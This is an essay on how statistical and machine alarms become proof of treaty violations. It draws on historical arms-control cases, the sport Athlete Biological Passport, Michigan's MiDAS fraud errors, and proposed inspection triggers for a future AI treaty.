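| Case | Who repeated the measurement | Innocent explanation | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Laboratories in four countries tried and found no toxins | Bee droppings, contaminated tests | 2.5 years, but no US retraction by 2001 |
| Aluminium tubes | Nobody disputed it | Rockets | 2 years for the IAEA, 3 for the US Senate |
| Particles in Iran | IAEA laboratories, with a review by scientists from five countries | Contaminated imports | 2 years for most of the highly enriched particles |
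| North Korea | Laboratories in Europe and the United States | Mixed waste, uneven irradiation | 9 months to a finding, but the amount is still unknown |
| CFC-11 | Two stations and four modelling groups | Leaks from old foam | 1 year to locate the source, less than 3 to confirm the fall |

The yellow rain case suggests distrusting a measurement until an independent laboratory has repeated it. If US officials had waited for results from the Army laboratory and Porton Down, they would probably never have made the toxin charge. This rule also fits the North Korea and CFC-11 cases, where several laboratories or stations contributed to the result.

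Other specialists could repeat the measurements of Iraq's aluminum tubes, but the charge that the tubes were for centrifuges was still wrong. The enriched uranium particles found in Iran were also real, as were the seismic magnitudes of Soviet nuclear tests that American analysts converted into inflated yields. Repeating a measurement protects against laboratory errors, but not against a bad inference from a correct result. Rerunning a classifier on the same image has the same limitation.

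The inferences that held up had passed tests they could have failed. If the CFC-11 had come from old foam, it would have kept leaking after the Chinese inspections, and investigators might have found none at the foam factories. In Iran, the particles might not have matched the Pakistani parts. In the tubes case, the decisive test was a comparison with Iraq's existing rockets, and senior officials made the accusation even though that comparison was available from the start and contradicted it.

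How much each charge claimed also mattered. The IAEA's Board accused North Korea of refusing access without specifying an amount of plutonium, so doubts about the bomb estimate have not undermined its finding. The CFC-11 researchers named a region and a gas but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the production, and no noncompliance finding against China appears to have followed. This may also explain why the dispute ended so well. China could close illegal factories without admitting that the state had cheated, whereas no government could have blamed a secret plutonium plant on a few rogue firms. Good statistics alone might not have achieved the same result against a state that was hiding a weapons programme.

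The charge against Syria was correct, but it is the hardest case for any rule based on independent checks, because Syria cleared the bombed site before inspectors could see what had stood there. Independent checks make a false charge less likely, but a state can prevent them by destroying the evidence, so their absence is weak evidence of either guilt or innocence.

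## What procedure could turn a statistical flag into proof?

No arms control treaty seems to set out how a statistical alarm becomes proof, but other institutions have had to settle the question. Anti-doping authorities in international sport accuse some athletes because of a pattern in their blood tests. The US state of Michigan once accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud because of a computer program's output. The anti-doping authorities put an alarm through several checks before charging an athlete, while Michigan often made no checks before accusing someone. The authorities use a published statistical model and Michigan's program seems to have followed rules that people wrote, so neither system is machine learning in the usual sense.

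### How sport handles an improbable blood test

Blood doping increases the number of red cells, so more oxygen reaches the muscles. Athletes do it by injecting EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce red cells, or by transfusing their own stored blood. Such a transfusion leaves no foreign substance for a laboratory to find. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009, a running record of blood values such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of young red cells.

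For each new test, a Bayesian model calculates the range expected for the athlete's result if they are healthy and clean. The range for the first test comes from a reference population, and each later result adjusts it to the individual. *Athlete biological passport* (2024), a review of the method, says the model also accounts for factors such as sex, age, altitude and type of sport. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, a result raises an alarm if it falls outside the range that should contain 99 percent of a healthy, clean athlete's values. The 2023 edition also treated an unusual run of up to five results as a formal alarm if normal variation would produce it less than once in 1,000 times. Under the 2027 rules, such a run only leads staff to consider a review.

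The 1 percent false-positive rate applies to each test. If the tests were independent, a clean athlete who took 32 of them would have a 28 percent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99^32). A flag therefore only starts a review. A tribunal wrote in the Athletics Integrity Unit's *World Athletics v Kibet Koech* (2026) that a flag does not "by itself, constitute a basis for a charge".

In the review, an expert who doesn't know the athlete's name compares how likely the values would be with doping and with normal physiology or illness. The expert then chooses "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition". Only "likely doping" sends the case to two more experts, who don't see the first opinion. If all three agree after reviewing the same data, they write a joint report. The athlete receives the report and its data and can offer an explanation. The sports body brings a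 charge only if the experts unanimously reject that explanation. The athlete can still have a hearing and then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which considers the case afresh.

Requiring unanimity removes many false alarms but also loses some real cases. Suppose each expert accepts 11 percent of false alarms, as Sandia's most reliable workers did with the 90-percent software, and recognises 90 percent of real doping cases. If the experts' errors were independent, all three would accept only about 1 false alarm in 750, but all three would recognise only 73 percent of real cases. The experts study the same data, so their errors are probably not independent, and they will probably all accept more than 1 false alarm in 750.

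WADA's rules forbid anyone to disclose the experts' initial comments in legal proceedings, because those comments are informal and often based on incomplete information. This lets experts speak freely, but an athlete can't find out whether any of them had doubts at first.

### Two cases before the sports court

*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports that sports bodies had used the passport to establish more than 180 violations. Nobody knows how many of those athletes were clean, because there is seldom independent proof of whether an athlete doped. The court's reasoning in disputed cases is more informative than the count.

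The first sample from the Spanish cyclist Ibai Salas, in January 2017, scored 141 on an index combining haemoglobin and young red cells. His usual level was probably between 90 and 100. Three experts estimated that even on the assumptions most favourable to him, an undoped man would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a score. A Spanish tribunal annulled his punishment because it considered the passport unreliable without corroboration. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected that view in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Spanish Anti-Doping Agency & Ibai Salas Zorrozua* (2020). It held that a passport can establish a violation if it convinces the judges, together with any other evidence, that doping caused the abnormal values.

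Salas had asked to see the model and its software. The judges refused, saying it was "only a statistical model which triggers alerts" and that the case rested on the experts' reading of blood values he already had. This is not entirely convincing, because the experts' own report quoted the model's 99 and 99.9 percent figures. The judges also gave a better reason, which would not be available to an accuser with a secret classifier. They cited an earlier ruling that scientists had repeatedly validated the model and that it was essentially public, so others could replicate it.

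In the second case, *World Athletics (WA) v. Norah Jeruto*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport instead cleared the athlete, a runner who was a world champion in 2022. Three of her samples from September and October 2020 had abnormal values, and the experts concluded that she had very probably used EPO. Jeruto said in her defence that she had caught COVID-19, and the judges found that the more likely cause.

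Her evidence was modest but hard to fake afterwards. She had photographed a box of prescription medicine for respiratory illness on 21 August 2020 and declared it on a doping control form two weeks later, before she knew that anyone suspected her. Her blood also contained clues outside the model's main measures. The youngest red cells had increased much more than young red cells as a whole, which one expert said fitted an infection better than EPO, and her white cell count was the lowest in all 32 of her samples. The 1 percent false-positive rate applies to healthy athletes, so it does not measure how often an infection would raise an alarm. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of such effects, still judges the passport's limits rather robust.

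The judges also required World Athletics, the sport's governing body, to give a plausible account of how and why Jeruto had doped. World Athletics suggested that she might have experimented with small doses or used them in training. The judges found this weak because anyone could say the same about any abnormal result. Attributing a small tremor at Lop Nor to an unseen cavity has the same weakness. WADA's 2027 rules tell experts that they need not be convinced of any specific doping scenario, so the court could still reject a case that the experts unanimously supported.

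In the Jeruto award, the judges approved an earlier ruling that abnormal values are a "necessary but not a sufficient proof" of doping. That ruling also warned against assuming that doping is probable just because the values would be improbable in a clean athlete, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Specialists sometimes make this mistake. *Athlete biological passport* labels results at 99.8 to 99.9 percent "practically proved doping". If that percentage describes the range a clean athlete should stay within, the label is wrong, because the probability of doping also depends on how common doping is.

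### Michigan accused people directly

Michigan bought its system, called MiDAS, after the 2008 recession. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties (University of Michigan STPP, 2024). Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. When the state re-examined 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

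A fuller review then covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The table gives the results from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

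Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. It began refunding $20.8 million, and the state had already dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as WKAR (2017) reported.

The share upheld is close to a positive predictive value, so a finding by the program alone was right about one time in seven. Findings that also went to an investigator were right more often, but some of the difference may come from which cases the agency referred, since it didn't choose them at random. Even with an investigator, nearly half of the findings were wrong, so adding a human to the process is not enough by itself.

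In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the program was wrong to label them as fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks of the claim. A treaty inspectorate can likewise mistake an imbalance in a state's accounts for deliberate cheating, or assign a shipment to the wrong period because its date is vague.

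The agency also had a financial interest in finding fraud. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In August 2015 the agency stopped using the program to decide cases. Trained staff now investigate every case and contact the claimant or employer when they need more information.

### What sport has that treaties lack

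Salas accepted the sports court's authority when he applied for a licence to race, but a state can join a treaty without accepting any court's authority over a charge of cheating. In nuclear safeguards, a board of governments decides, and those governments may be allies or rivals of the accused. In the Jeruto case, by contrast, three arbitrators heard opposing scientists question each other's explanations and then had to publish their reasons.

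WADA can also compare an athlete with a large reference population of presumably innocent athletes, using blood that laboratories analysed in a standard way. States are harder to compare, because there are fewer than 200 and no two have the same industry, geology and army. An inspectorate can build a history for a single site, as WADA does for an athlete, but if the site was breaking the treaty from the start, the baseline would include the violation.

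An athlete's name is also easier to hide from a reviewer than a nuclear site's, because a blood profile looks much like any other, whereas an analyst of nuclear sites will recognise many of them from the air. And a state can demolish a building before inspectors arrive, while an athlete can't change a value that a laboratory has already recorded.

### Should a machine judge compliance?

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed a verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of the subject since. Russia called Trump's proposal "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

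The White House published no plan. On 15 December 2025, Under Secretary DiNanno, who later accused China over Lop Nor, told delegates in Geneva that AI might help states with their voluntary reports under the convention, flag risky research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He said AI could "possibly" support verification one day, but he didn't mention AI when he discussed verification at the end of his speech. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a long-time participant in the convention's meetings, officials sidestepped questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

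No detailed US design appears to have become public since. The convention's working group has until December 2026 to finish. In August it was still negotiating its main report, and it ended that session with a short procedural report (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)).

Verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is technically difficult because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Fluegel notes that some experts therefore think true verification may be impossible, and that none expects AI to solve the problem alone. He values the proposal mainly as a political opening. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software can't create a verification regime that states haven't agreed to, though it could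 help them compare information.

In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) say AI could help monitor research, procurement and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. They want purpose-built, auditable systems, supported by multilateral cooperation and international standards. They argue that AI can't replace human judgment in serious compliance decisions.

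Few people openly disagree with that last point, but it leaves open which people judge, what they see, and whether anyone can overrule them. These choices matter because people also make mistakes. Human judgment produced the yellow rain charge and the error about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and Michigan's investigators were wrong in almost half of their cases.

Machine analysis could also arguably be fairer than national intelligence. A government chooses whom to spy on and which findings to publish, and it rarely publicises an ally's violations. An international body could run the same classifier, with the same threshold, on every party's sites. It could measure the classifier's errors, which is hardly possible with an informant, and let the accused state's scientists examine them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari similarly expect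 findings from a neutral secretariat's staff to be harder to dismiss as political than findings from a rival state.

But applying the same threshold to everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose developers trained a classifier mostly on European factories, and its false-positive rate is 1 percent in Europe and 5 percent in central Asia. An innocent factory in central Asia is then five times as likely to be flagged as one in Europe, even though nobody intended this. The argument for fairness holds only if the parties can measure and correct such differences, which depends on the procedure.

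### A possible procedure

Suppose the parties to a treaty want to use a classifier to look for prohibited sites in commercial satellite images. The table shows a series of checks applied to the earlier example of 10,000 site-years and ten violations. The share of cases that passes each check is invented.

| Check | Real violations left | False alarms left | Probability that a remaining case is real |
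|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier raises an alarm | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| A separately built classifier agrees | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Three experts agree | 7.2 | 2 | 78% |
| The state's reply doesn't explain the alarm | 6.5 | 1 | 87% |
| Inspectors find physical evidence | 4.5 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

(The second classifier repeats 10 percent of the false alarms and the experts accept 20 percent of what remains. Innocent states explain half of the rest, and inspectors wrongly confirm 1 in 100.)

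The steps before the inspection raise the probability of a violation to 87 percent, just short of the 90 percent that the earlier decision rule required for a charge. The inspection makes the case conclusive, but more than half of the real violations drop out during the procedure. Nobody can charge the states responsible yet, but they haven't been cleared, and the inspectorate can keep watching them.

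#### Agreeing on error rates in advance

Before anyone runs the classifier, the parties agree on the highest false-positive rate they will accept and on what they may do after an alarm, such as question the state or visit the site. With 2,000 sites and a rate of 1 percent, they should expect about 20 false alarms a year. That is far fewer than the IAEA's nearly 3,000 field verifications, but visiting an undeclared site causes much more friction than a routine visit.

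Agreeing on the threshold in advance prevents a government from lowering it when it wants to catch a rival. But the negotiations take years, and a state with something to hide will argue for a threshold so high that the classifier rarely flags anything.

#### Blind tests on jointly held data

A neutral laboratory then tests the classifier on images whose correct labels the developers have never seen. Every party supplies pictures of its own mines, factories and power plants, and inspectors visit a random sample of these sites to confirm the labels. By the rule of three, the classifier must process about 300 innocent cases without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent. The laboratory needs that many cases from each region, because the classifier may work badly in only one of them. To test whether the classifier detects violations, the laboratory would have to rely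 on mock-ups and the few historical examples.

Many governments won't want to identify thousands of industrial sites to their rivals. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to exchange data on their test sites, but took 16 years to ratify the agreement. A cheating state can also supply innocent buildings that look like its secret one. The classifier will then seem unreliable in the test, or will learn to ignore similar buildings if developers later train it on these.

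#### A frozen and recorded version

Once the classifier has passed, the laboratory keeps a copy and gives every party its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Practically any edit to the file would produce a different string, so the parties can later confirm that the accuser used the tested version without having a copy they could use to practise evading it. The laboratory also logs each image, setting and output, so that others can see how many sites and dates the software searched before it flagged this case.

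Freezing the classifier and checking its hash is the easiest part of the procedure. A matching hash shows that nobody changed the software, but not that the software works correctly. A frozen classifier also becomes outdated as building styles and sensors change, and each update needs another round of blind tests.

#### Independent reruns

Two laboratories, each trusted by a different group of states, run the frozen version on the same images. This would expose a fabricated output, but an honest error in the classifier would appear in both runs. One laboratory therefore also needs to build its own classifier from different training data, which roughly doubles the cost of development. The table is based on the assumption that the two classifiers share few errors, and most of the benefit disappears if they don't.

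The laboratories also need the original images, which excludes most pictures from spy satellites. A government whose only evidence is secret can't use this procedure.

As in sport, the three experts then review the case separately and, where possible, without the country's name. WADA doesn't treat a review as invalid if the experts later work out who the athlete is. A treaty body would have to accept this more often.

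#### A right of reply

The accused state receives the images, the outputs, the measured error rates and the experts' reasons, and has a fixed period to answer. An innocent state can often settle the matter with a delivery record or a building permit. Some innocent states won't be able to answer without revealing a conventional military secret, so a poor reply shouldn't count as an admission of guilt.

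A guilty state can use any delay before an inspection to alter the site, as Iran did at the Kalaye workshop. The inspectorate should therefore order fresh images of the site before it sends the file, and ask for access the day it sends the file.

The anti-doping timetable would also be too slow for some treaties. WADA gives the first expert a week, the other two another week, and all three a month for their joint report, so the athlete hears nothing for about six weeks. After a suspected underground nuclear test, inspectors would look for leaking xenon-133, a radioactive gas with a half-life of about five days. More than 99 percent of it would be gone in six weeks, so the inspection has to come before most of the expert review.

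### Getting inspectors to the site

Under the test ban treaty, a state could request an inspection based on the monitoring network's data, its own lawfully gathered intelligence, or both. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 would have to vote in favour, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

Past votes in the IAEA's 35-member Board suggest how hard it might be to get a visit approved. The finding against Syria in 2011 had the support of 49 percent of the members, and the finding against Iran in 2025 had 54 percent. Both fall short of the 59 percent that the test ban treaty requires, although the 2026 vote to report Iran to the Security Council, with 66 percent, would have passed. The comparison is rough, because the treaty's council would have different members and would be approving only a visit. The procedure is not available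 until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by the United States and China, among others.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected state has a right to managed access, which means it may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in some other way.

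No state has used its right to request a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights when the suspected state has a powerful protector. An accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser.

If the parties agreed in advance that any machine's alarm above a certain threshold would lead to a visit, no government would have to accuse another to start an inspection. The inspectorate could add random visits so that the arrival of inspectors wouldn't reveal whether there had been an alarm. If it made 20 visits a year because of alarms and 60 at random, three out of four visits would not be due to an alarm. Even a weak alarm can justify a visit, and a public accusation would remain a separate step.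 But states that have never used their existing inspection right might not agree to automatic inspections.

### Automatic triggers in an agreement on AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose such triggers for a possible future treaty on AI development. Their proposal came from a research event in April 2026, where participants studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. The parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time in treaties between two states, while an institution supplied the inspectors about 47 percent of the time in treaties among many states. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate.

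A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest computing sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked anomalous or a party to the treaty requested a visit. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because the researchers think verification shouldn't depend on one state's willingness to accuse another.

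They leave the calibration of these triggers to later work, but it would affect how many false alarms inspectors had to follow up. If the network checked 500 data centres every week with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would send inspectors on about 26 needless visits a year. An inspectorate could probably manage 26, but a rate of 1 percent would mean 260.

Interpreting a real anomaly may be harder still. The researchers note that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors can't tell from a jump in electricity use which one a company is building. They would have to learn what the computers had been doing. Managed access could let them examine records on the premises while the company protects its models and its customers' data, but nobody has yet shown that such records would be complete and genuine.

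The inspectorate would also need people who can judge what they find. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so a classifier that took a year to test could be out of date before it was used. Simple triggers that need no training, such as a limit on electricity use or on the number of chips at an undeclared site, would be easier to agree on and quicker to test.
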